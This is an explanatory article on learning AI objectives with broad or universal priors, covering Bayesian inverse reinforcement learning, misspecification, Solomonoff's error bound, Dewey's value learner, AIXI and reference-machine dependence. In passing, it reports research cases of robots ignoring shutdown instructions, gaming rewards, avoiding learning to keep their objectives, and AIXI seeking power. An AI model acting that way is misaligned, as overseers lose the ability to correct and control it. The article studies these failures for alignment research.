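# Broad and universal priors over objectives as a remedy for misspecification

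## Learning an objective from evidence, and what a narrow prior does

A prior over objectives is a probability distribution over what people might want an artificial agent to bring about, which the agent holds before it sees any evidence. An objective is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or history of events, with higher numbers for better ones. Economists call this rule a utility function. In reinforcement learning, where the number arrives step by step, it is usually called a reward function. The agent observes what people choose, shifts probability towards the objectives that explain those choices, and acts on the result. A known defect is that the agent can never learn an objective to which its designers gave zero probability at the start. One proposed remedy is to make the prior very broad, or even universal, meaning that it gives some weight to every objective a computer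 program can express.

The more common design gives a system one objective and treats it as known. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this a mistake, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as board games. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook case in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

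### Bayes' rule for objectives

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward function from behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a probabilistic form, on the ground that several quite different reward functions usually explain the same behaviour. Write u for an objective, P(u) for its prior probability and D for the choices observed so far. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of u after the evidence:

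P(u | D) = P(D | u) P(u) / Σᵥ P(D | v) P(v)

The sum runs over every objective v in the hypothesis class, the set of objectives with prior probability above zero. It only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one, and it cancels when we compare two objectives. Their posterior odds equal their prior odds times the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under each objective.

The term P(D | u) is the feedback model: how probable each human choice is, given an objective. People make mistakes, so the standard model makes choice noisy. A person with objective u picks option a with probability

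P(a | u) = exp(β u(a)) / Σ exp(β u(b))

where the sum runs over all the options b open to the person. This is the Boltzmann model, so called because the formula has the same shape as one in statistical physics. The parameter β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. If one of two options is better by one unit, the person picks it 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. As β grows without limit, choice narrows to the best options, with equal probability for each, as Lazarski and Fisac (2026) note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*.

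When a choice has later consequences, the model replaces u(a) with the total reward that the person can expect after a if they act well from then on. Ramachandran and Amir also assumed that the person chooses in the same way throughout, so the agent can multiply the probabilities of the individual choices to get the probability of the whole record. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still starts from the same noisy-choice model and rule. Many versions fix β in advance, although nobody knows its true value for a real person.

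### Assistance games and Goodhart's law

In the assistance games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot interacts with the human instead of passively observing. Both act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts from a prior over reward functions and updates it as they interact. Since both gain when the robot understands the human, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without the designer adding either incentive by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about the reward. Much of the interest in these games comes from the result that a robot uncertain about human preferences has a non-negative incentive to let a human switch it off. Russell notes that a related guarantee, that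 such a robot has non-negative value to people, requires assumptions about the prior's bias and its support (roughly, the objectives it does not exclude). In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built small games in which a programming error gives the robot a wrong family of reward functions, so its posterior does not converge to the truth and it ignores an instruction to shut down.

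A learned objective that is almost right may not do almost as well as the true one, because a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimises it (Goodhart's law). Suppose an agent scores 1,000 plans, and each score is the plan's true value plus an independent error. Values and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest score will be about 4.6 on average, but the true value of that plan will be only about 2.3, because picking the top score selects for lucky errors as much as for good plans. With a million plans the figures are 6.9 and 3.4, so the gap between score and true value grows as the agent searches more plans. More search still helps in this example, but where very large errors are much more common than very large values, the winning score can be nearly all error.

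Errors can also occur in exactly the situations that the designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a robot that drives through lava because it maximises its designer's stated reward. The paper proposes a Bayesian remedy, in which the robot treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one, assuming that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment but may be wrong elsewhere.

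Bayesian reasoning solves the problem that Goodhart's law describes when the prior is right. An agent that knew the two distributions in the example would halve every score before comparing plans, and its estimate for the winning plan would then be correct on average. But this correction comes entirely from the prior, so an agent with a wrong prior is again optimising an imperfect measure.

### Zero probability and the nearest wrong hypothesis

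Bayes' rule multiplies the prior P(u) by the likelihood of the evidence, so if the prior is zero, the posterior is zero whatever the evidence. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of an agent that is certain from the outset that a quantity equals 0, and whose posterior therefore stays at 0 forever. Theorems on Bayesian learning guarantee convergence to the truth if different hypotheses predict different evidence, except possibly when the truth lies in a set of hypotheses with prior probability zero. Realizability is the condition that the truth is among the hypotheses, and a model that fails this condition is misspecified.

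What a misspecified agent comes to believe depends on a measure of distance between predictions. Let P(y) be the true frequency of each possible choice y, and Q(y) the frequency that a hypothesis predicts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the hypothesis from the truth is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The divergence is zero if the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. It is the average amount, per observation, by which the log-probability under the truth exceeds the log-probability under the hypothesis. These differences add up over observations, so after n independent choices the odds between two hypotheses have shifted by a factor of about exp(n × d) in favour of the one with the smaller divergence, where d is the difference between their divergences. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*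 (Berk, 1966) is the classical source for the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends this result to models with infinitely many parameters and derives how fast the posterior concentrates.

A small example shows how badly a narrow prior can fail. A person chooses repeatedly between options A and B and picks A 60% of the time. The agent considers only two hypotheses, that the person picks A 80% of the time or 40% of the time, and gives them equal prior probability. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, each frequency corresponds to a difference in utility between the options.

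| | Frequency of A | Utility of A minus utility of B | Divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 60% | +0.41 | 0 |
| 80% hypothesis | 80% | +1.39 | 0.105 nats |
| 40% hypothesis | 40% | −0.41 | 0.081 nats |

The 40% hypothesis fits the person's choices better, although it predicts the wrong majority choice. Each time the person picks A, the odds for it halve, because it gave A a probability of 0.4 and the 80% hypothesis gave 0.8. Each time the person picks B, the odds triple (0.6 against 0.2). Five typical choices, three of A and two of B, therefore multiply the odds by 9/8, and 400 choices in the same proportion multiply them by (9/8)⁸⁰, or about 12,000. The agent now assigns odds of 12,000 to 1 that the person prefers B by the same margin by which the person actually prefers A. If it had settled on the 80% hypothesis, it would have overestimated the preference for A but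 still chosen correctly for the person between A and B every time.

The figure of 12,000 assumes exactly 240 choices of A. With 250, the 80% hypothesis would lead by about 4,900 to 1, and it would be ahead after 400 choices in roughly three runs out of ten. So by then the agent is usually very sure of one hypothesis, but which one depends partly on luck. With more choices, luck matters less, and after 10,000 the chance that the 80% hypothesis still leads is below 1%.

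The posterior does not reveal the error, because it shows only how probable the hypotheses in the class are relative to one another. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives a starker example with two hypotheses, one that a signal appears with some frequency q, above one half but below 100%, and the other that it appears with frequency 1 − q. If the signal appears every time, the agent grows more certain of the first hypothesis, and therefore that the signal will appear with frequency q from now on, even though the record becomes less and less probable under both hypotheses.

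Berk showed that when several hypotheses tie for nearest, the posterior need not settle on any of them. If the person picked A half the time and the two hypotheses predicted 40% and 60%, the odds would forever swing between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other. The evidence may also depend on the agent's own behaviour, so *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) defines the nearest hypotheses separately for each action, and counts a model as correctly specified only if a single hypothesis matches the true distribution under every action. Finally, the hypothesis with the nearest predictions may not be the nearest in what matters to the person, as the reversed preference in the example shows.

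### Three things that can be misspecified

A class of objectives is misspecified if it does not contain the true objective. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot carrying a cup. Its owner pushes the arm down to keep the cup close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses mentions distance to the table, so the robot treats the push as evidence about something else. Bobu and colleagues point out that tracking uncertainty does not help, because the robot only compares its hypotheses with one another and does not check whether any of them is correct. They propose that the robot estimate the rationality parameter β along with the objective, and treat a low β under every hypothesis as a sign that the class is too small.

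A prior can give the true objective too little weight even if it doesn't rule it out. Enough informative evidence will overcome any nonzero prior weight, however small, but the agent may have to act before it has that evidence. Lazarski and Fisac give an example in which a robot helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. At one stage, the intended shape needs a block at the side, while for the other shape the side and the top are equally good. The robot starts with a probability of 25% on the intended shape. A flawless builder places the block at the side, which is twice as probable under the intended shape, so the robot's probability rises to 40%. This is still below half, so the robot completes the wrong shape. In this game, no move by the person can prevent that if the robot starts with a probability below one third on the intended shape.

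Finally, the feedback model is misspecified if people don't choose in the way the agent assumes. Russell's example is a chess player who blunders: a machine that assumes perfect rationality might conclude that the player wanted to lose. The Boltzmann model instead assumes that every option has some chance of being chosen, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a perfectly optimal person violates this assumption by never taking some actions. Such an error can mislead an agent even when its class of objectives includes the true one. Suppose that, for the person who picks A 60% of the time, A really is better by 1.39, as in the 80% hypothesis, but the person chooses more erratically than the agent assumes, with a β of 0.29 instead of 1. The true objective then has half of the prior probability, but after the same 400 choices the agent rejects it at odds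 of 12,000 to 1.

The obvious remedy for a missing objective is to widen the class of objectives the agent considers, and researchers have begun to do so. Earlier work on assistance games mostly used about ten possible goals or fewer; *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰. Bobu and colleagues doubt that this can fully solve the problem, because even a complex class may omit what a person cares about, and a more expressive class can explain away more of the evidence that something is missing. Still, if the class does contain the truth, giving it even a very small prior weight can make a large difference. If the agent in the example had given one part in a million to the hypothesis that the person picks A 60% of the time, then after the same 240 choices of A and 160 of B, the odds favoring that hypothesis over the 40% hypothesis would be more than 200 million to 1.

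## How a universal prior over objectives is built and what it guarantees

A hypothesis that starts with a one-in-a-million probability can still end up the most probable, but only if someone has thought of it and added it to the class. A universal prior removes that step by including every objective that a computer program can calculate. The probability of each objective depends on the length of its program. Ray Solomonoff devised the scheme in the 1960s as a general method for predicting sequences of symbols. Most of the theorems about it still concern prediction, and only some of their guarantees carry over to objectives.

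### From programs to probabilities

The construction starts from a universal machine, a computer that can simulate any other computer given a suitable program. An objective u is a program that reads a history of events and outputs that history's utility. We assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, because without a bound the expected utility of an action may not exist.

There are infinitely many programs, so their probabilities cannot all be equal and have to shrink. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points to the infinite series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to one, and explains that no such series can cover a set as large as the real numbers. Such a series can cover all programs, because there are only finitely many of each length. The set of all possible objectives is too large, so even a universal prior gives zero probability to the objectives that no program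 computes.

A natural choice is to give a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. To keep the total weight finite, the standard approach is to use a prefix-free language, in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Without this restriction, all 2^ℓ strings of ℓ bits could be programs, so the weights for each length would add up to one and the total over all lengths would be infinite. If a machine for a prefix-free language reads coin flips until it has a complete program, it reads a particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ. No two programs can come up in the same run, so the weights add up to at most one, a result known as Kraft's inequality.

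Many programs compute the same objective, and the Kolmogorov complexity K(u) is the length in bits of the shortest one. The *Treatise* compares a string of one thousand 9s, which a short loop can print, with a random number of a thousand digits, for which the shortest program has to contain the digits themselves. Objectives differ in the same way. A rule that counts the money left at the end of a journey needs only a short program, while a thousand unrelated ratings for a thousand situations need a program about as long as the table of ratings. The universal prior is

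P(u) = 2^−K(u) / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^−K(v) over all computable objectives v. Since Z is at most one, P(u) is at least 2^−K(u). The value of K(u) depends on the choice of universal machine, though for any two machines the difference stays below a fixed number of bits.

A small example with five objectives illustrates the prior. A travel assistant is inferring what its user looks for in a train journey. The user turns down a cheaper and faster train that leaves at six in the morning and takes one that leaves at nine. Both trains are direct. The program lengths are invented and unrealistically short, but only the differences between them affect the result. The table uses the Boltzmann model with β = 10.

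| Objective | Program length | Prior | Utility of the 9:00 train minus the 6:00 train | Probability of the choice | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price | 10 bits | 71.1% | −0.2 | 12% | 47.0% |
| Shortest journey | 12 bits | 17.8% | −0.1 | 27% | 26.5% |
| Fewest changes | 13 bits | 8.9% | 0 | 50% | 24.6% |
| Price and time together | 15 bits | 2.2% | −0.2 | 12% | 1.5% |
| Price and time together, but no departure before eight | 20 bits | 0.07% | +0.3 | 95% | 0.37% |

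Suppose the last objective is the true one. It is ten bits longer than the first, so it starts out 1,024 times less probable. A single choice multiplies its probability by about five, and after seven more choices of the same kind it becomes the most probable objective, at 57%.

### Dominance and Solomonoff's error bound

Write D again for the feedback so far. The probability that the agent as a whole gives to D is an average over all the objectives:

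M(D) = Σ P(u) P(D | u)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. For the true objective, u*, this means

M(D) ≥ P(u*) P(D | u*) ≥ 2^−K(u*) P(D | u*)

This property is called dominance. The factor 2^−K(u*) does not depend on D, so it stays the same as the record grows. In the train example, the last objective's share is exactly 1/1,441, so the probability the agent assigns to a record is always at least 1/1,441 of its probability under the true objective.

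Dominance guarantees that the mixture's total loss, measured in bits of surprise, exceeds that of any rival program by at most the rival's complexity. The mixture is still not the best predictor of every sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a sequence of zeros, on which a program that always predicts zero loses nothing, while the mixture loses a little because it also gives weight to other programs.

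Solomonoff's own result concerns the error in the predicted probabilities. Suppose that the feedback really does arise from u* in the way the agent assumes. Let p(x) be the true probability of option x at some choice, given everything before it, and m(x) the agent's probability for the same option. Then

E Σ Σₓ ( p(x) − m(x) )² ≤ K(u*) ln 2

where the inner sum runs over the options at one choice, the outer sum runs over all choices without end, and E stands for the average over the records that could arise. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* dates the first estimate of this kind to fourteen years after Solomonoff's original theory, and calls it the key result that justifies the method for long sequences of low complexity.

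The proof starts from dominance, which implies that the logarithm of P(D | u*) / M(D) is at most K(u*) bits, or K(u*) ln 2 nats. The average of this logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the record and the agent's. This divergence is a sum of one term for each choice, and each term, in nats, is at least the squared error at that choice. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses the same steps for any countable class of hypotheses, with the logarithm of one over the prior weight in place of K.

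For the train example, the limit on the total error is ln 1,441, or about 7.3. Each choice between two trains adds at least 0.02 to the total if the agent's probability is wrong by ten percentage points or more, so on average there can be at most about 364 such choices, however long the user keeps travelling. An objective whose program is ten times as long may lead to about ten times as much error. When the hypothesis fully determines the feedback, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a simpler version, in which the number of wrong predictions is of the order of the complexity.

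The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero in the long run. But an agent could still predict almost perfectly for ten thousand journeys and then make large errors on the first day of a rail strike, if the hypotheses that agreed about ordinary days disagree about strikes.

### Predicting the feedback without learning the objective

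Solomonoff's bound applies only to predictions of feedback. An objective predicts feedback only when combined with a feedback model, and a universal prior over objectives does not change that model. If the real user chooses trains in a way the Boltzmann model does not allow for, the bound no longer applies, however broad the class of objectives. The bound also covers only the choices the user actually faces.

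Suppose that the user also loves sleeping cars, that this takes three more bits to express, and that no train on offer has one. The objectives with and without sleeping cars then give the same probability to every choice the user makes, so their odds stay at the prior value of 8 to 1 in favour of the shorter, wrong one. The agent can come to predict the user's choices perfectly and still be wrong about what the user would want on a night journey. Statisticians call an objective identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would single it out, and a broad prior does not make it identifiable. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. For instance, adding 0.1 to the utility of every history changes neither the user's choices nor the agent's best action.

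*How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* goes further, arguing that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself, because almost the whole problem lies in how to update it, and because observations reveal preferences only to someone who already makes assumptions about how the two are connected. This is right about where the assumptions enter, but it understates what a nonzero prior guarantees once they are made. If the feedback model is correct and the true objective u* is in the class, then for any fraction ε, the chance that the posterior of u* ever falls below ε times its prior is at most ε. The agent gets this posterior by dividing the prior by the ratio M(D) / P(D | u*), which has an average of at most one at every stage if u* is true, so it seldom becomes large. For the traveller with the twenty-bit objective, there is at most a 1% chance that the probability of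 that objective ever drops below 0.0007%. New evidence, such as a timetable with sleeping cars, can therefore always raise the probability of a true objective that the agent has come to neglect.

### Dewey's value learner and later proposals

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, introduced the value learner, an agent with a probability distribution over utility functions that it revises as it interacts with the world. Dewey objected to reinforcement learning because, in the real world, it can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and people have other goals. A value learner can learn and maximise any utility function that it does not know at first, so long as its designers provide "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". It chooses the action a with the highest value of

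Σₕ P(h | past, a) Σᵤ P(u | h) u(h)

Here h ranges over the complete histories that could follow, including everything the agent would observe and do. The first factor is the probability of h if the agent takes action a. The second sum is the average utility of h, weighted by the probabilities the agent would give to the objectives after experiencing h.

This last detail gives the agent a reason to gather information. *Value learners & wireheading*, which restates Dewey's rule in words, describes a drone that can bring a sandwich to a person's home or workplace. Suppose the drone assigns a 60% probability to the person wanting it at home, delivery to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0, and calling first reveals the right place but subtracts 0.1. Flying straight to the home is worth 0.6. Calling first is worth 0.9, because in each possible future the drone judges the delivery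 by what the person has told it. If the drone judged every future by its present probabilities, calling would seem to be worth only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.42, so the drone would not call.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe how two simpler designs fail. In one, the agent uses the same distribution over utility functions at every step, so it never learns. In the other, the agent maximises whatever objective it currently believes in, and would try to avoid learning so that its future self keeps pursuing a similar objective. Dewey's rule avoids both problems, but an agent following it may gain from steering the evidence towards objectives that are easy to satisfy.

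Dewey's rule works with any prior over utility functions, and a universal prior is the broadest candidate. In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) remarked that Dewey gave only a general framework, without the technical details of how to achieve safety. In their proposal, the agent describes the world as a passive environment plus other agents, each with its own program. The length-weighted prior applies to each description as a whole, so a person's values enter as part of a short explanation of their behavior, and there is no separate prior over utility functions.

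Potapov and Rodionov tested the idea in small simulated worlds with two agents. They counted the bits that the first agent needs to record its experience, with and without a second agent in its model. The model with the second agent starts out longer because it includes that agent's table of rewards, but after enough steps it gives the shorter description overall. In another experiment, the first agent estimated the second agent's values by repeating an action in a given state and counting how often that state recurred. The second agent then earned almost as much as when the first could see its rewards directly. These results support the claim that the values of others can be part of the shortest explanation. They do not show that an agent could find such an explanation, because Potapov and Rodionov wrote the competing models themselves and did not search among all programs.

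Everitt and Hutter came closer to a universal prior over utility functions themselves, but left its construction as an open question. Their agent has one set of beliefs about the rewards it will receive and another about the true utility function. Their main result requires the two to give the same probability to each reward whenever the reward sensor is intact. They ask whether anyone can find Solomonoff-style priors for both that meet this condition. Such priors would not automatically be consistent, because one would favour short programs for the agent's whole stream of experience and the other would favour short programs for the utility function. In their experiment, they used only ten utility functions and weighted each by one over its rank in order of simplicity.

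The guarantee of non-negative value that Russell discusses depends on the prior's support and bias. A universal prior has support as wide as computability allows. It is biased toward short programs, but the construction does not establish whether people's actual objectives can be written as short programs.

### AIXI and general utility functions

The best-known agent with a universal prior has no uncertainty about its objective at all. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, receives an observation and a numerical reward at each step, and it acts so as to maximise the total reward it expects. It does not know its environment, the rule that produces observations and rewards in response to its actions. Its beliefs are the mixture

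ξ(e | a) = Σ 2^−K(ν) ν(e | a)

where ν runs over environments, and ν(e | a) is the probability of the observations and rewards e in environment ν if the agent takes the actions a. The mixture has the same form as M, and the dominance argument works in the same way. But AIXI uses it to learn which actions will bring reward. It cannot entertain the thought that a high reward was a mistake and that people wanted something else, because reward is its goal by definition. For a value learner, a reward is at most evidence about the goal.

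Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that maximising reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power even at the expense of its creators, whatever rewards they gave it. They replace the total reward with a general utility function over histories. The function must be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make little difference. Without continuity, there may be no best plan. In their example, an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it first presses a button. It should press at some point, but it always does better by waiting one more step.

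Wyeth and Hutter's agent still knows its utility function. Dewey's value learner nevertheless fits the same format, because the average

U(h) = Σᵤ P(u | h) u(h)

depends only on the history h. It is therefore a single, fixed utility function over histories, and the value learner is the agent that maximises it. The learning consists in how U depends on the evidence within h. Wyeth and Hutter's proof that a best policy exists then covers the value learner too, provided that U is continuous. This is a real restriction, since evidence that arrives very late can still swing the posterior from one objective to another.

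Wyeth and Hutter also address a side effect of using all programs. No algorithm can pick out the programs that predict forever, so the mixture has to include some that stop after a finite history. Under such a hypothesis, the probabilities of the next events add up to less than one. The missing probability is usually interpreted as the agent's chance of dying, and the designer then has to say how good each finite history is. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that ignorance of what comes next is an equally natural interpretation, and they study a cautious agent that assumes the worst continuation.

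Whether the missing probability is interpreted as death or as ignorance can reverse the agent's decision. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent can take a safe reward of 1 at each step, or try for a reward of 2 with a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^−t. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the end means death. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every later step, so the risky policy is worth 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. A universal prior over objectives contains similar programs, which return a number for some histories and run forever on others, so its designer also has to decide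 what value to give those other histories.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI might develop beyond the human level, describes Universal AI as the theoretically well understood endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. AIXI is part of this theory, but both AIXI and Wyeth and Hutter's version of it need someone to supply the reward or the utility function. The theory is much less settled for an agent that has to learn its objective, as Everitt and Hutter's open question illustrates.

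### Incomputability and the truncated prior

No computer can calculate the universal prior. To be sure that no shorter program prints a given string, a computer would have to run all the shorter programs, but some of them never stop, and no general method can tell which ones. A computer can still approximate the string's complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it, from above by running all programs in parallel and noting the shortest that has printed the string so far. This estimate never goes up and eventually reaches the true value, but nobody can tell when it has. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) therefore describes Kolmogorov complexity as incomputable but limit computable, and Solomonoff's predictor as also incomputable. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work that obtains limit-computable approximations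 to AIXI.

No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs assign the same number to every possible history, so an agent cannot always tell whether two programs represent the same objective. It can assign weights to programs rather than objectives, giving each program of length ℓ the weight 2^−ℓ. The shortest program for u has length K(u), so the programs for u have a total weight of at least 2^−K(u). Dominance therefore holds even if the agent doesn't know K(u). But the agent still cannot filter out the programs that fail to return a number for some histories.

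A computable version keeps only the programs of at most L bits and stops each one after T steps. By Kraft's inequality there are at most 2^L such programs, so a computer can run all of them, and dominance and the error bound still hold for every objective that remains in the class. L = 20 gives at most about a million programs. L = 100 could give about 10³⁰, which would take about 40 trillion years to run at a billion programs per second. An objective whose shortest program is longer than L bits again has a prior probability of zero. If the true objective is one of these, the agent moves towards the nearest hypothesis it has, like any other misspecified agent, although a class of a million programs is likely to contain a closer one than a class of two.

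Another approach is to train a neural network to imitate the mixture. Li and Teng describe earlier work that trained networks on sequences from randomly chosen programs with limits on length and running time, with the idea of relaxing the limits as the networks grow. A network that predicted such sequences as well as possible would give the same probabilities as the Bayesian mixture, without having to run the programs each time. Real networks fall somewhat short of this, and Li and Teng ask how much of Solomonoff's guarantee remains. Let η be the network's shortfall, the number of bits by which its average loss exceeds that of the ideal mixture. For a truth of complexity K, they prove that the total squared error is at most of the order of

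K + η 2^K

and that for infinitely many truths some network with this shortfall does as badly as that.

An example shows why the second part holds. Suppose a history has a probability of one in a million under the mixture but is certain to occur in one environment. Suppose also that the network guesses at random for the 10,000 steps after this history and makes its usual predictions everywhere else. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, and the history occurs in only one in a million sequences, so the network's average loss rises by at most 0.01 bits. In the environment where the history always occurs, each guess adds 1/2 to the squared error, or 5,000 in all. The exact mixture's total squared error is at most about 14 in an environment with a prior weight of one in a million.

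Li and Teng show that if the true objective is drawn at random from the prior, a shortfall of η bits adds at most η ln 2 to the expected error, or about 0.007 when η is 0.01. But this average counts each objective in proportion to its prior weight, so one with a weight of one in a million hardly affects it. If human objectives need long programs, they get little prior weight, and a network could have a very small average loss and still predict badly for them.

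Li and Teng's results also suggest a partial remedy. Suppose the designers take a fraction λ of the training sequences from a family of cases they consider important. The average extra error on that family, compared with a predictor designed for it, is then at most on the order of log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was under the original prior. With λ = 0.1 and a shortfall η of 0.01 bits, this is a few units, compared with 5,000 in the example above. To use this for objectives, the designers would need some idea of which ones people are likely to have, which a purely universal prior does not require.

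## Dependence on the programming language and the description of the world

The universal prior weights each objective by the length of its shortest program, and that length depends on the programming language. "Lowest price" is a very short program in a language with a built-in command for comparing fares, but a longer one in a language where the program has to define what a fare is. The designer measures length in the language of a particular universal computer, called the reference machine. Two designers who choose different reference machines start with different priors.

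### The invariance theorem

A universal machine can run programs written for any other machine if it first reads an interpreter, which makes it behave like that machine. Write K_U(u) for the complexity of objective u on machine U, and K_U(V) for the length of the shortest interpreter that makes U behave like V. Then

K_U(u) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(u)

because the interpreter, followed by V's shortest program for u, is itself a program for u on U. This is the invariance theorem, in the form given by Müller in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. It also holds with the machines swapped, so the two complexities never differ by more than the longer of the two interpreters, whatever the objective.

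If a program is a million bits long, an interpreter of 1,000 bits changes its length by at most 0.1%. But a difference of 1,000 bits changes a program's probability by a factor of 2^1,000, however long the program is.

Suppose that two objectives each need 200 bits on one machine, so they start out equally probable. On a second machine the true objective needs 250 bits and the false one 150, which makes the false one 2^100, or about 10³⁰, times as probable at the start. If each observation is twice as probable under the true objective, 100 observations bring the odds back to even, and ten more make the true objective about 1,000 times as probable as the false one. Human choices are often weaker evidence. When the person in the earlier example picks A 60% of the time, each choice favors the true hypothesis over the one that predicts 40% by only about 0.117 bits on average, so making up the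 100-bit difference would take about 855 choices. If both objectives predict the same feedback, no number of observations will change the odds.

When the feedback does distinguish the objectives, the theorem is a good argument for the universal prior. A finite number of extra observations can make up for a poor choice of machine, but not for a prior of zero. Solomonoff's bound on the total squared prediction error also rises only moderately in this example, from about 139 to about 173.

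But the constant can be very large. Müller takes a string of a million random bits, which has a probability of about 2^−1,000,000 on an ordinary machine. A modified machine prints this string if its program is a single 0, and if the program begins with a 1, the machine runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The modified machine is still universal, but the string now has a probability above one half. A designer could use the same trick to give any computable objective a prior probability of at least one half, and the program for every other objective would be only one bit longer.

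### Machines that mislead an agent

The invariance theorem limits how much a bad choice of reference machine can worsen predictions. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that there is no such limit for decisions. They constructed two universal priors over environments that make AIXI, the reward-maximising agent, act badly.

The indifference prior applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. On the machine that defines this prior, every program starts with a key of m bits, one for each step. If the agent has two possible actions, each bit determines whether the machine swaps them before passing the agent's choice to the environment. All keys have the same weight, so the agent assigns probability one half to a swap at every step, and it cannot use earlier steps to predict later swaps. Every action then has the same expected reward,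 and the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how its designers break ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits. The result fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow any computable policy π that the designer of the machine chooses. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. The new mixture is

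ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

where ε is a small positive number. It is still universal, because every environment in ξ keeps some weight. The odds for ν against ξ are 1/ε to 1. As long as the agent follows π, the two predict the same observations, so these odds never change. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and only ξ offers any reward after a deviation, so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore follows π whenever ξ predicts an average reward above ε for doing so.

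With ε = 0.01, the odds are 100 to 1 and a deviation is worth at most 0.0099. An agent following a policy that earns 0.02 will then never try one that would earn almost 1. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, but π gets only every third bit right. The agent therefore earns 1/3 on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. They also show that, on a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum on a standard measure of machine intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments.

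The agent learns from what it sees, and its forecasts of the rewards from its own policy converge to the truth. But it never deviates from that policy, so it never observes that it can do so without disaster, which would refute ν. This problem does not arise in some settings. If the agent can always recover from a mistake and plans far enough ahead, its results approach the best possible. An agent that considers only the next reward also succeeds at predicting sequences. Leike and Hutter discuss a modified agent that explores more, whose average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero on any machine. But it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

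### The same problem for objectives

A value learner with a universal prior over environments has the same weakness, with "reward 0" replaced by "a future that the agent considers worthless". The construction also works on the prior over objectives. Suppose a travel assistant always books the first train on the list. One possible objective values good journeys, and another values them only if the assistant has always booked the first train. On a badly chosen machine, the program for the second objective could be shorter, with prior odds of 100 to 1 in its favour. If the first train is worth 0.3 and the best train 0.9, booking the first train is worth 0.3 under both objectives, while booking the best has an expected value of 0.9/101, about 0.009. The user rates each journey afterwards, but while the assistant books the first train, both objectives predict the same ratings. The ratings therefore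 don't change the odds, and the assistant keeps booking the first train.

Unlike AIXI's environment, the user can give evidence about actions the agent has not taken, for example by remarking that the nine o'clock train would have been better. If this remark is 100 times more probable under the ordinary objective, the odds become even, and booking the best train is now worth 0.45. The reweighting thus carries over to objectives, but it does permanent damage only if the feedback is limited to what the agent has already done.

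### The search for a natural machine

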